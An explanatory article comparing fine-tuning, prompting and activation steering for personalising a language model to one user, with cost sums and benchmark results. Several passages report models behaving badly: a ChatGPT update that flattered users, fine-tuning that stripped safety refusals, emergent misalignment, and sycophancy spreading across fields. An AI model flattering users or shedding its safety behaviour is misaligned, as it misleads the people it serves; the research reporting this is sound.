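# Fine-tuning, prompting and inference-time steering as ways to align a language model with an individual user

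## The claim and the three ways to adapt a model to one user

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it on a large body of writing and then on people's judgements of its answers, which gives it the same default manner for everyone. Personalised alignment means fitting its answers to what one person wants, including their length, formality, subject matter and amount of explanation. Engineers have three main ways to do this: changing the model's weights through further training (fine-tuning), changing the text that goes into it (prompting), and changing its internal states while it runs (steering).

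In *Effectively Steer LLM To Follow Preference via Building Confident Directions* (March 2025), Song, Han and colleagues argued that fine-tuning is costly, that prompting is hard to control, and that steering avoids both problems.

### What pooled training leaves out

Ines, an invented user, has had sixty exchanges with a chat assistant. When she asked about work, she gave a thumbs-up to short answers and a thumbs-down to long ones. When she asked about cooking, she liked long answers that gave the reason for each step and explained what to do if the sauce splits. She has never stated this preference, so it is implicit, and we have to infer it from her user history, the record of her past requests, texts, choices and ratings. If she typed "keep work answers short", that would be an explicit preference. Sixty exchanges is a realistic number. *Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses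 one dataset that averages about 68 past items per user and another that averages about 61, though it warns that new or infrequent users often have fewer than ten.

An ordinary assistant misses Ines's pattern because of how developers train it. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters first compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those marks. Finally, they fine-tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this method relies on the assumption that when raters disagree, pooling their marks recovers the true signal. But there may be no single true signal about how long a recipe should be.

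When training pools many raters' preferences, the reward model gets the question and the answer as input but not the rater's identity, so it has to give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data, the standard method ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer's score rises with the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to the alternatives. If 60 of every 100 raters prefer the short answer to a cooking question and 40, including Ines, prefer the long one, the short one ranks higher, and further training pushes the model towards short answers for all 100.

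The rule also leaves out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less, and the poorer students who depend on that information lose it. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 point of benefit when the chatbot leaves the grant out, and the other 20 per cent gain 10 points when it is included. Including the grant then gives a higher average benefit, 2.0 points compared with 0.8, but loses the pairwise vote by 80 to 20.

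A pooled reward model can still treat work and cooking differently because the question is one of its inputs, but it has no input for the user. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) says the reward should be r(x, y, u), a function of the question x, the answer y and the user u, whereas the pooled version has only x and y. The formula still needs the question because one person's wishes change with the occasion, as Ines's do.

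Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual ratings in two datasets and found that raters diverged on about 39 per cent of the answer pairs in one and 24 per cent in the other. The most common cause was answer length, which contributed to 38 and 44 per cent of the disagreements they analysed. Errors in the answers contributed to 14 and 24 per cent, so not all of the disagreement was a matter of taste. The reward models they examined favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

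The problem is worse because models give such similar answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries sets of four answers to everyday requests. They had selected three of the answers in each set to reflect different values, such as religious or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country, but when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, their answers clustered in one part of that range and matched only 41 per cent of the human preferences. This similarity limits user histories as well as training data. If every cooking answer Ines ever received had been of middling length, her ratings could hardly show that she wanted a long one.

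OpenAI said much the same in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, it wrote, "a single default can't capture every preference". Gârbacea (2026) goes further in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, arguing that the "average user" served by training on pooled preferences may not exist. She would still apply the same safety rules to everyone.

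Siththaranjan and colleagues and *Diverging Preferences* both present reward models that estimate the spread of opinion as well as its centre. These models can flag a question on which people split 60 to 40, but to predict which side Ines is on, a system needs information from her that she may never have stated explicitly. *APM* (Spohn, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) adds that people who use a chat assistant read answers and seldom write any, so a history like hers usually contains no example of the answer she would have liked best.

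### Inside the model

We can see where information about Ines could enter a model by following one question through it. Mistral 7B is a convenient example because Song and colleagues experimented on a version of it, and Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) published its dimensions in *Mistral 7B*.

The model first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 32,000. It turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers. These lists pass through 32 layers, one after another. Each layer updates every token's list, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called its activation, written h. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for each of the 32,000 possible next tokens. It picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

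The weights, written together as θ, are the roughly seven billion numbers that govern this arithmetic. (In the paper by Song and colleagues, θ instead stands for the user's hidden preference.) Training sets the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every question and every user. Activations exist only while the model runs, and they differ from question to question. A ten-token question produces ten lists of 4,096 numbers at each layer.

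### Three ways in one notation

M(x; θ) is the answer that a model with weights θ gives to the question x, and Hᵤ is the history of user u. Each way of adapting the model changes a different part of M(x; θ). The formulas below simplify those of Du and colleagues.

Prompting changes the input:

M(x; θ) becomes M(x ‖ φ(Hᵤ, x); θ)

The sign ‖ means "joined to", and φ is any procedure that selects or summarises the relevant part of the history. For Ines, φ might retrieve the five past exchanges most similar to the new question and add them to the prompt, or it might add a two-line profile with her preferences for brief answers at work and thorough ones in the kitchen. An instruction that she types herself also becomes part of the prompt.

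Fine-tuning changes the weights:

M(x; θ) becomes M(x; θ + δᵤ)

Here δᵤ is the change from further training on Ines's sixty exchanges. Full fine-tuning can change all seven billion weights. More often, engineers freeze θ and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

Steering leaves both the question and the weights alone and changes an activation on its way through the model:

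h becomes h + αv

The steering vector v is a list as long as h (4,096 numbers in Mistral 7B) and represents a direction such as "towards shorter answers". The steering strength α sets how far to push in that direction, and at α = 0 the model behaves exactly as before. An engineer also has to choose the layer and the tokens at which to add the vector. To personalise the model for Ines, the engineer must get v from her history.

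*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes full fine-tuning, LoRA and steering as changes to the same operation inside a layer, which multiplies an incoming activation h by a table of weights W and adds a fixed list b, giving Wh + b. Full fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW and may also change b. LoRA also adds a ΔW, but builds it from two thin tables, so it needs fewer entries. Steering adds a vector v, scaled by α, to the result, which is equivalent to changing only b. For one table in Mistral 7B with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full ΔW has about 16.8 million entries, a LoRA adapter of rank 8, a typical small size, has 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

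Fine-tuning produces a shift of ΔWh, which depends on h and so can differ between a question about a spreadsheet and one about a stew, whereas steering produces the same shift, αv, for both. A fixed vector that pushes the model towards short answers therefore does so on Ines's cooking questions too, unless another mechanism turns it off or replaces it.

Prompting can be described the same way, because the added text changes the activations of every token after it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) cites earlier evidence that all three methods amount to simple ("low-rank") changes to the weights. The three can be compared in a common notation, but they are not interchangeable. The same paper reports that prompts tend to shift activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, a pattern that popular steering methods do not reproduce.

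### The argument for steering

Song and colleagues, who worked at the University of Minnesota and Amazon, do not number their premises, but their abstract and introduction contain four.

1. Fine-tuning is costly. They call it "extremely costly when the model size is large". (See "What it costs to fine-tune a model for each user".)
2. Prompting is hard to control, and it usually needs a human instruction to set the direction. (See "In what sense prompting is hard to control".)
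3. Steering needs neither optimisation, meaning training by repeated small corrections to the model, nor an explicit instruction from the user. ("How steering is computed from a user's past texts" explains the procedure, and "What 'optimisation-free' and 'no explicit instruction' mean" examines the two phrases.)
4. Theory can guarantee the performance of steering. Earlier steering methods had no such guarantee, they write, and they offer two theorems to fill the gap. (See "What each approach guarantees".)

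From these they conclude that steering is "an ideal method" for personalisation when the wanted direction is easy to read from a user's history.

The third premise has two parts. The first, that steering needs little or no optimisation, separates it only from fine-tuning, because Song and colleagues say the same of prompting. The second, that steering needs no instructions, separates it from prompting, but they do not claim this for every kind of steering. In their comparison of methods, an earlier technique called activation addition requires the user to say what is wanted. Their own algorithm, CONFST, does not require this because it derives its vector from past texts.

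Cost, control and guarantees are reasons to prefer one method over another only if both work. The four premises do not cover how strongly each method makes the wanted preference show in the output (its target effect), or what else it changes, such as fluency or safety (its side effects). The sections "Fine-tuning, prompting and steering measured on the same tasks" and "How steering fails: strength, unreliable inputs and safety" compare the methods on both.

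Song and colleagues claim only that steering captures a "rough" direction of personalisation, and they recommend it where "precise alignment is not necessary". Their examples are adapting the style of the language and keeping to a topic. They measure conciseness by counting words, since a user who likes concise answers should get fewer of them. They add that aligning a model with hundreds of styles and topics would take a more accurate method than theirs. In Ines's case, "shorter" is a rough direction. "Short at work, long in the kitchen, and always with the reason for each step" requires more precision, because it combines two opposite directions with a rule for choosing between them.

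## What it costs to fine-tune a model for each user

Song and colleagues' first premise is that fine-tuning is costly. Zhang, Adila and colleagues (2025) agree in *Personalize Your LLM*, calling it "prohibitively expensive" to customise a model for every user. The cost has five parts. To fine-tune a model for Ines, a company has to get enough of her data, pay for the training computation, store the result, have her version ready when she asks a question, and train again when her tastes change. Some of these costs now come to a fraction of a cent per user, but others are still serious.

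### From full fine-tuning to LoRA

Fine-tuning repeats one small step many times. The computer runs the model on a question x from the training data and checks how much probability the model gives to each token of the wanted answer y. The error, or loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the answer's t-th token. The loss falls as the wanted tokens become more probable. A procedure called backpropagation then goes back through the layers and calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss. These values make up the gradient, and a program called the optimiser uses them to adjust the weights slightly so that the loss falls.

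Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight, which takes far more memory than answering questions. Training with Adam, a common optimiser, stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, a model with seven billion weights needs 112 GB, plus room for the activations. The same model can answer questions in about 14 GB, at two bytes per weight. Training also produces a complete second model, so each user's model would take up another 14 GB.

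Adapters such as LoRA avoid this. They belong to what *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) calls parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family that also includes methods which train a small subset of the model's own weights. With LoRA, a layer that multiplied an activation h by a table of weights W₀ now computes

W₀h + BAh

In LoRA, ΔW is the product BA. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns, where r is the rank. Together A and B hold r × (m + n) numbers. A low rank makes the correction less flexible. At rank 8, A reduces the 4,096 numbers in h to eight, and B computes the correction from only those eight.

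LoRA saves less computation than memory. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* that backpropagation still has to run through the whole frozen model to reach the adapter. Each training step therefore takes more computation as the model grows, and Song and colleagues had large models in mind.

### One adapter for each user

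*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (Tan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each user a separate adapter. The method, called OPPU for "One PEFT Per User" (PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning), has four steps.

1. Train the model on the task, such as writing headlines, with data from other people. This teaches it what a headline is, but nothing about the target user.
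2. Freeze that model and attach a new LoRA adapter for the user.
3. Train only the adapter, on the user's own history. If the history pairs inputs with outputs, such as articles with the headlines a journalist gave them, the outputs serve as the wanted answers. If it contains only texts, such as old tweets, the adapter trains on predicting each next token in them.
4. Load the adapter whenever the user sends a request. The system can also put a profile or some retrieved history into the prompt.

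Ines's history does not quite fit step 3, because she has rated answers but not written any. A company could use the answers she liked as the wanted outputs. These would be short for work questions and long for cooking questions. One adapter could in principle produce both, because BAh depends on h.

Tan and colleagues tested OPPU on the 100 users with the longest histories in each task. The average length of these histories ranged from about 56 items for tagging films to about 960 for rating products. Ines, with sixty exchanges, is near the bottom of that range, and a new user with five is well below it. Xie and colleagues note that one person's interactions are often too few to learn from.

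Other people's data can make up for much of this. *PerFit* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a LoRA adapter shared by everyone with a separate LoRA for each user. The shared adapter sorted news articles into the right category 79 per cent of the time, and the personal ones 59 per cent. The personal adapters were also much worse at writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets, though slightly better at writing titles for academic papers. OPPU, which trains the personal adapter on top of a model already trained on the task, beat the shared adapter on all six tasks.

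After that first stage, a short history may be enough. When Du and colleagues cut the average history from about 59 items to 6 in an abstract-writing test, OPPU's main score fell by less than 2 per cent. This somewhat overstates how well the adapter works with a short history, because the model also had examples in its prompt.

### Training time

Published figures for training one OPPU adapter differ by a factor of about sixty. *Personalized Pieces* (Tan, Liu and Jiang, 2024) gives about 20 minutes on one RTX A6000, a workstation graphics processor (GPU). *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average of 20.44 seconds.

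The length of the history probably matters more than the differences between the models used in the experiments. The 20-minute figure is for rating products. In the original OPPU tests, users in that task had about 960 items of about 212 tokens each, so one pass through a history covered roughly 203,000 tokens. For tagging films, a pass covered about 5,100 tokens. Ines's sixty exchanges would probably be much closer to the film-tagging figure, unless her recipes were very long.

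A million users would require about 333,000 GPU-hours at 20 minutes each, or about 5,700 at 20.44 seconds each. At one US dollar per GPU-hour, that is 33 cents or just over half a cent per user. A company that charges for its assistant could afford either at least once per user. These figures are for models with about seven billion weights, and a model ten times larger would need roughly ten times the computation.

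Someone who wants a personal model without sending their history to a company's servers cannot simply train one on a phone, because phones have too little memory. Augenstein and colleagues note that high-end phones have 12 to 16 GB for everything they run. The weights of one typical phone model take up 3.2 GB even after compression, and training a model needs several times as much memory as using it to answer.

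One way to reduce the training is to reuse other people's adapters. *Personalized Pieces*, by Tan and colleagues, describes a method called PER-PCS that sorts users into 50 groups by their histories and trains an adapter for the most active user in each group, called a "sharer". It then splits each adapter into pieces, one pair of A and B tables for each place where LoRA changes the model, and gives each piece a short list of numbers called a gate.

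To build an adapter for Ines, the system runs her history through the model and compares her activations with the gates at each layer. It then blends the pieces that match best, without any gradient training on her data, and stores only the choice of pieces and their proportions. PER-PCS used about a seventh of OPPU's computation and a thirty-eighth of its storage. In the classification tasks it kept more than 99 per cent of OPPU's performance, and it did relatively well for people with fewer than 20 items.

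### The storage sum

Llama-2-7B, the model in the original OPPU experiments, has 32 layers and uses tables with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns to relate tokens to one another. Suppose a rank-8 LoRA changes two of these tables in each layer:

8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers per table

65,536 × 2 × 32 = 4,194,304 numbers per user

At four bytes per number, that is 16.8 MB. Tan and colleagues' *Personalized Pieces* reports about the same size for OPPU, 17 MB per user, and Du and colleagues report 18 MB for their own rank-8 adapters. Their steering method, FleetPilot, keeps fewer than 100 vectors per user, which take up less than 1 MB.

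The comparison slightly overstates how much storage steering saves. Du and colleagues store their vectors at two bytes per number, and an adapter stored the same way would take 8.4 MB, about ten times as much as 100 vectors.

The table scales these figures to a million users, with storage at an illustrative 2 US cents per gigabyte per month.

| What the company stores for each user | Size per user | Size for a million users | Monthly bill for a million users |
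|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of a seven-billion-weight model, two bytes per number | 14 GB | 14,000 TB | $280,000 |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter, four bytes per number | 16.8 MB | 16.8 TB | $336 |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapter, two bytes per number | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB | $168 |
| 100 steering vectors, two bytes per number | 0.8 MB | 0.8 TB | $16 |

In this example, steering saves a service with a million users at most $320 a month in storage. All the adapters would fit on one large hard drive. A real service would keep several copies on faster, more expensive storage, but even at ten times the price, each adapter would cost about a third of a cent per month. For a hypothetical model twice as wide, with 80 layers, the same kind of adapter would take up 84 MB, and storing a million of them would cost about $1,700 a month at the original price.

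An adapter's size matters more when it has to be sent over a network. Liu and colleagues consider a system in which the main model runs on a company's servers and each person's adapter stays on their phone. Over a 10-megabit-per-second connection, uploading a 16.8 MB adapter takes more than 13 seconds, while uploading 100 steering vectors takes less than one second.

Their own method, PerFit, makes the trained part smaller. It leaves the weights alone and edits the activation h:

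h becomes h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The table R picks out a few directions in h. Training sets R, W and b, which together determine the new values in those directions, and the rest of h does not change. PerFit first trains one such edit on all users' data, because Liu and colleagues found that personal information moves most users' activations in a common direction. It then trains a second, smaller edit for each user.

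PerFit used 92.3 per cent fewer trained parameters than OPPU on average and matched or beat it on most measures. Cutting the 4.2 million parameters above by the same proportion would leave about 1.3 MB. That would remove most of FleetPilot's storage advantage, though PerFit still needs gradient training for each user.

### Serving many versions at once

With full fine-tuning, serving is a worse problem than storage. An 80 GB GPU has room for five 14 GB models. If a sixth user asks a question, the server has to remove one model and load another before it can answer.

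With LoRA, all users share W₀, so the server can multiply the activations for Ines and fifty other people by W₀ in one operation, then add each person's own BAh. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the shared part takes about 16.8 million multiplications per token and the personal part 65,536, or 0.4 per cent as many. A thousand adapters take up about 17 GB, so they fit on the same GPU as the model. Punica and S-LoRA, two serving systems from 2023, batch requests this way, and S-LoRA can serve thousands of adapters from one GPU.

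An engineer can also add BA to W₀ permanently, which removes even that small extra computation. But then the whole model is specific to one user again, so this suits a phone better than a shared server.

Answering a question with an adapter can take less computing time than answering it with a long prompt. In tests for Tan and colleagues' 2025 hypernetwork paper, requests took an average of 32 milliseconds with the plain model, 36 with an OPPU adapter and 462 with the user's full history in the prompt. Requests with only two items retrieved from the history took 45 milliseconds. If training and answering used the same hardware, a company that would otherwise send a long history with every question could make up for 20 seconds of training after about fifty requests.

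### Generating an adapter instead of training one

In the same 2025 paper, Tan and colleagues generate LoRA adapters with a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. They call the method Profile-to-PEFT.

For Ines, a language model would first summarise her history. The system would add the past exchanges most relevant to her new question and turn this text into a list of numbers. The hypernetwork would take that list and a code for each position in the model, and output the A and B tables for every position. Because the relevant exchanges differ between a work question and a cooking question, she could get a different adapter for each.

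Producing an adapter took 0.57 seconds. Training the hypernetwork took 27,167 seconds, or about seven and a half hours, but a company does this only once. Tan and colleagues calculate that the time saved on individual adapters makes up for this training time after 1,450 users. The hypernetwork's results were slightly better than OPPU's on average, but worse on some tasks, including product ratings.

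Augenstein and colleagues designed a version for phones. The phone's own language model, with a small adapter added, condenses examples of the user's writing into a list of numbers, which small networks turn into a LoRA adapter for that user. This takes only forward passes, the same kind of computation as answering a question. The phone can then delete the hypernetwork's extra weights and keep the user's adapter. They trained the hypernetwork on one set of people and tested it on others, using models with one and two billion weights. In most of the tests on writing reviews and Reddit posts, more than three quarters of users got better results than with a single shared adapter.

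A hypernetwork can only apply what it has learned from the people in its training data. Augenstein and colleagues expect it to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly, and think only fine-tuning on that person's own data would help much. PER-PCS should have the same weakness, since it builds every adapter from pieces of other people's adapters.

Profile-to-PEFT gives some evidence against this worry. Tan and colleagues kept small, isolated groups of users with unusual profiles out of training, and the method still beat OPPU on average for them. The variety of the training users mattered more than their number. Going from 10 groups of similar users to 50 improved the results, while adding more users from the same groups hardly helped. But people with unusual profiles may still want fairly ordinary answers, so this test may not show how well the method would work for Ines, whose profile may look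 ordinary even though her combination of preferences is rare.

### Retraining when tastes change

An adapter records what a user liked up to the day of training. If Ines takes a cookery course and no longer wants the reason for each step, the model will keep explaining them until someone replaces her adapter.

Refreshing a million adapters every day, at 20.44 seconds each, would take about 237 GPUs running continuously. Profile-to-PEFT would need about seven. Du and colleagues argue that tastes can change within hours, in which case even a daily refresh is too slow. OPPU already allows a simple partial remedy, which is to put the most recent exchanges in the prompt and use the adapter for older habits.

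More frequent training does not solve the problem of contradictory data. OPPU trains on the whole history, so Ines's adapter might be trained on thirty old signs that she wants explanations and three new ones that she doesn't. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that interests change and conflict, but leave the choice of which items to keep to later work. They tested what they call behaviour shift by training on the 100 past items least similar to the current question, and OPPU held up better than retrieval. But those items were merely about other things, so the test is little evidence of how OPPU would handle a user who has changed her mind.

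A company also has to remake every user's adapter when it replaces its model, because each adapter is a correction to the old model's weights, W₀. It has to remake steering vectors too, because they refer to the activations of one model. It can reuse a written profile with the new model unchanged.

This may help explain why popular products use written memory. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. A note can take effect in the next conversation, and the user can read and delete it. An adapter is 4.2 million numbers that nobody can read, although Tan and colleagues warn that someone might be able to extract private information from them.

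### Side effects of training on one person

Song and colleagues say that prompting is hard to control, but fine-tuning can be too. One reason is overfitting, where the model picks up accidental features of a small dataset. If most of the short answers Ines liked were about spreadsheets, training her adapter on them may make the model bring up spreadsheets as well as keep answers short. Du and colleagues give overfitting as a reason to avoid training on a handful of interactions.

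Training can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with the data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, after which it complied with nearly any harmful request. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened the model's safety, though less. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

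In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on unsafe or sycophantic (excessively flattering or agreeable) answers. Each training run used answers from a single field, such as medicine or law. The researchers then counted how often the same fault appeared in other fields.

The two rates were closely related. The researchers converted each rate to a position on a bell curve, on which 16 per cent becomes −1, 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes 1. On this scale, the results for each pair of fields fell close to a straight line, and the line was mostly the same across models. A steeper line means that the fault spreads more.

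Changing the LoRA rank or using weight decay (a standard technique that keeps weights small to limit overfitting) hardly affected the slope. Either could reduce the spread of the fault, but mainly by making the training less effective. Training only the last three layers helped more. For unsafe behaviour that spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.37 with the last three layers and 0.63 with the first three. If 16 per cent of the do-it-yourself answers were unsafe to begin with, and the rate of unsafe medical answers then rose by one unit on the bell-curve scale, the do-it-yourself rate would rise to about 26 per cent with the last three layers and 36 per cent with the first three.

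With sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference. When half of a model's legal answers were sycophantic, about half of its answers in other fields were too. This matters for personalisation because people may well give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them. If Ines gave high ratings to answers that praised her cooking, a model fine-tuned on those ratings might also praise her tax return.

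We should be careful with that inference. Mukherjee and colleagues chose training data that showed the fault on purpose, and none of it was one person's mixed history of sixty exchanges. They also found that steering a model towards unsafe medical advice made it unsafe in other fields, so the problem does not belong to fine-tuning alone. ("How steering fails: strength, unreliable inputs and safety" takes this up.)

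The premise leaves out the cost of checking adapters for side effects. Running 200 test questions on each of a million adapters would take 200 million answers after every refresh. The 200 answers for Ines's adapter would be more than three times the number she has ever received. With a hypernetwork, a company could test only a sample of the adapters, but it might miss one that goes wrong.

Of the five costs, storage and serving no longer support the premise for a company that uses adapters. User data supports it in part, because new users have little history and other people's data helps less with unusual users. The cost of computation depends on how often the company trains. Training once costs cents or less, but training a large model separately for every user each time tastes or models change is still expensive. Retraining is therefore the strongest remaining support for the premise, though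 hypernetworks weaken that support for users who resemble the people in the training data.

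## In what sense prompting is hard to control

Song and colleagues' second premise is that prompting is hard to control. The phrase can mean at least five things. Suppose a company stores the sentence "keep work answers short and cooking answers thorough" for Ines and adds it to her prompts. She might then complain about any of these:

1. The model ignores the sentence. She asks about a spreadsheet and gets six paragraphs.
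2. The model follows the sentence at first but forgets it as the conversation grows.
3. Wording matters in ways nobody can predict, so that "brief" works and "short" does not.
4. There is no dial. If her work answers are still slightly too long, she has no number to turn down.
5. There was never a sentence to store, because she has not put her preference into words.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 also suggest that models often apply a remembered preference where it doesn't belong, a problem that Song and colleagues do not mention.

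### How a preference gets into the prompt

The simplest form of prompting is a standing instruction, which the user writes once and the software adds to every conversation. It works only for explicit preferences. A written profile is a summary of the user that a language model can write from the user's history, so Ines would not have to put her preferences into words herself.

Retrieved examples are the past exchanges most similar to the new question. Adding them to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). To find them, a small network usually turns the question and each past exchange into lists of numbers, and the software picks the exchanges whose lists are closest to the question's.

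Product memory combines these forms. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes ChatGPT's two memory settings. Saved memories are details the user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. "Chat history" also lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, but OpenAI warns that it does not retain every detail and recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. Chat history has covered all of a user's past conversations since April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The Decoder reports that a newer summary page sorts what ChatGPT has stored about a user into categories such as work, hobbies and travel, and that users can correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again.

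Claude, Anthropic's assistant, also builds a memory from a user's chats. Anthropic turns this on by default for individual plans and lets owners of company accounts decide whether to use it. Since August 2026, Claude has added topics to memory during a chat instead of summarising the conversation afterwards, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Users can read, edit and delete everything it remembers, and it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health unless they choose to include them, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

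Song and colleagues' claim that prompting usually needs a human instruction fits standing instructions well, but not a memory that the software writes on its own.

### What a profile costs

An adapter costs money when a company trains it. A profile costs money every time the model reads it. Suppose Ines's profile is 2,000 tokens long, she sends 300 requests a month, and input costs an illustrative 3 US dollars per million tokens:

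2,000 × 300 = 600,000 tokens a month

600,000 × $3 ÷ 1,000,000 = $1.80 a month

Prompt caching makes this cheaper. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a server can keep the results of processing the profile and reuse them for any request that begins with exactly the same text. Suppose that storing the profile costs a quarter more than the normal price, reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price, and the stored copy expires between conversations. If Ines's 300 requests fall into 60 conversations of five, the server stores the profile 60 times and reads it back 240 times:

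60 × 2,000 × $3.75 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.45

240 × 2,000 × $0.30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.14

The total is about 59 cents a month, a third of the original price. For a million users like her, the company would pay about $1.8 million a month without caching and $590,000 with it.

That is far more than the $336 a month it takes to store a million adapters, or the half a cent to 33 cents it takes to train one. The comparison is unfair to prompting, because the adapters were for a model with seven billion weights and the $3 price assumes a much larger one. But even at 10 cents per million tokens, the uncached profile would cost 6 cents a month, about ten times as much as a 20-second training run.

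The length of the text affects the cost more than caching does. Ines's whole preference fits in a sentence of about 30 tokens, which would cost less than 3 cents a month even at the $3 price. Sending a history of 147,000 tokens would cost 44 cents per question. Caching saves little on retrieved examples, because they change with each question.

### Ignoring and forgetting

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, a test of whether models follow a preference from earlier in a conversation. It has 1,000 pairs of a preference and a question, across 20 topics. The questions are chosen so that a generic answer would probably go against the preference. In one example, a user who dislikes jazz asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. Each preference comes in three forms: a direct statement, a choice between options, and a remark in a longer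 chat about something else. Unrelated conversations of up to about 100,000 tokens separate the preference from the question.

In a test of ten models, most followed a directly stated preference less than 10 per cent of the time when ten turns (about 3,000 tokens) separated the preference from the question. The models included Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 in two sizes, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

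The researchers then added a reminder to consider the user's earlier preferences, without repeating what they were. These are the results for questions about restaurants:

| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

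The table distinguishes failing to use a preference from failing to retrieve it. The reminder contained no information about the preference, so Gemini's rise from 7 to 91 per cent shows that it could still retrieve the preference from the conversation but was not using it without the reminder. After 300 turns (about 103,000 tokens), the reminder no longer helped Gemini or Claude, so they could effectively no longer retrieve the preference. With o1-preview, the reminder fixed both problems.

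Training can also replace the reminder. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 80 per cent of the topics, using answers it had written with the reminder. On the remaining topics, without the reminder, it did better than with any of the prompting methods they had tried, including retrieval. A company needs to do this training only once for all its users. Fine-tuning can therefore complement prompting, since general training can make a model better at following each user's prompt.

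All of these models are now old. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested newer ones on a benchmark called RealPref, which they published in March 2026 and later revised. It has 100 synthetic users with 13 preferences each, 1,300 in all. For ten of the 13, the user gives evidence in one of four ways:

- a direct statement;
- an explicit mention in a conversation about something else;
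- a hint, such as a rhetorical question about why anyone would use a treadmill;
- feedback scattered over several conversations, as when a user tries the gym, gives up, and later reports enjoying a dance class.

The other three preferences never come up, so the model has to infer them from the rest. Ines's case is closest to the scattered feedback, but RealPref has no thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which Guo and colleagues leave to future work.

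The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.3 70B and two sizes of Qwen3. Claude Sonnet 4 scored their answers from 1 to 5 on awareness of the preference, agreement with it and general quality.

The scores of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still fell significantly at every step as the conversation history grew from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000. The two GPT-5 models' scores fell again when the total stayed at 142,000 tokens but more of the unrelated text came after the preference, so how far back the preference appears matters as well as the length of the conversation.

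Some models also did worse when users expressed their preferences indirectly. Both GPT-5 models did best with direct statements, worse with passing mentions, and worst with hints and scattered feedback, which were about equally hard. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did best with direct statements. Llama 3.3 and the larger Qwen3 model showed no significant differences, but this probably doesn't mean they handle indirect preferences well. Guo and colleagues suggest that such models rarely use preferences when they write freely, however the user expresses them.

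At 142,000 tokens, a reminder helped the GPT-5 models about as much as retrieval or a set of worked examples did, though it added only 35 tokens to a prompt of about 147,000. At 247,000 tokens, retrieval helped them most because it put copies of the relevant exchanges next to the question.

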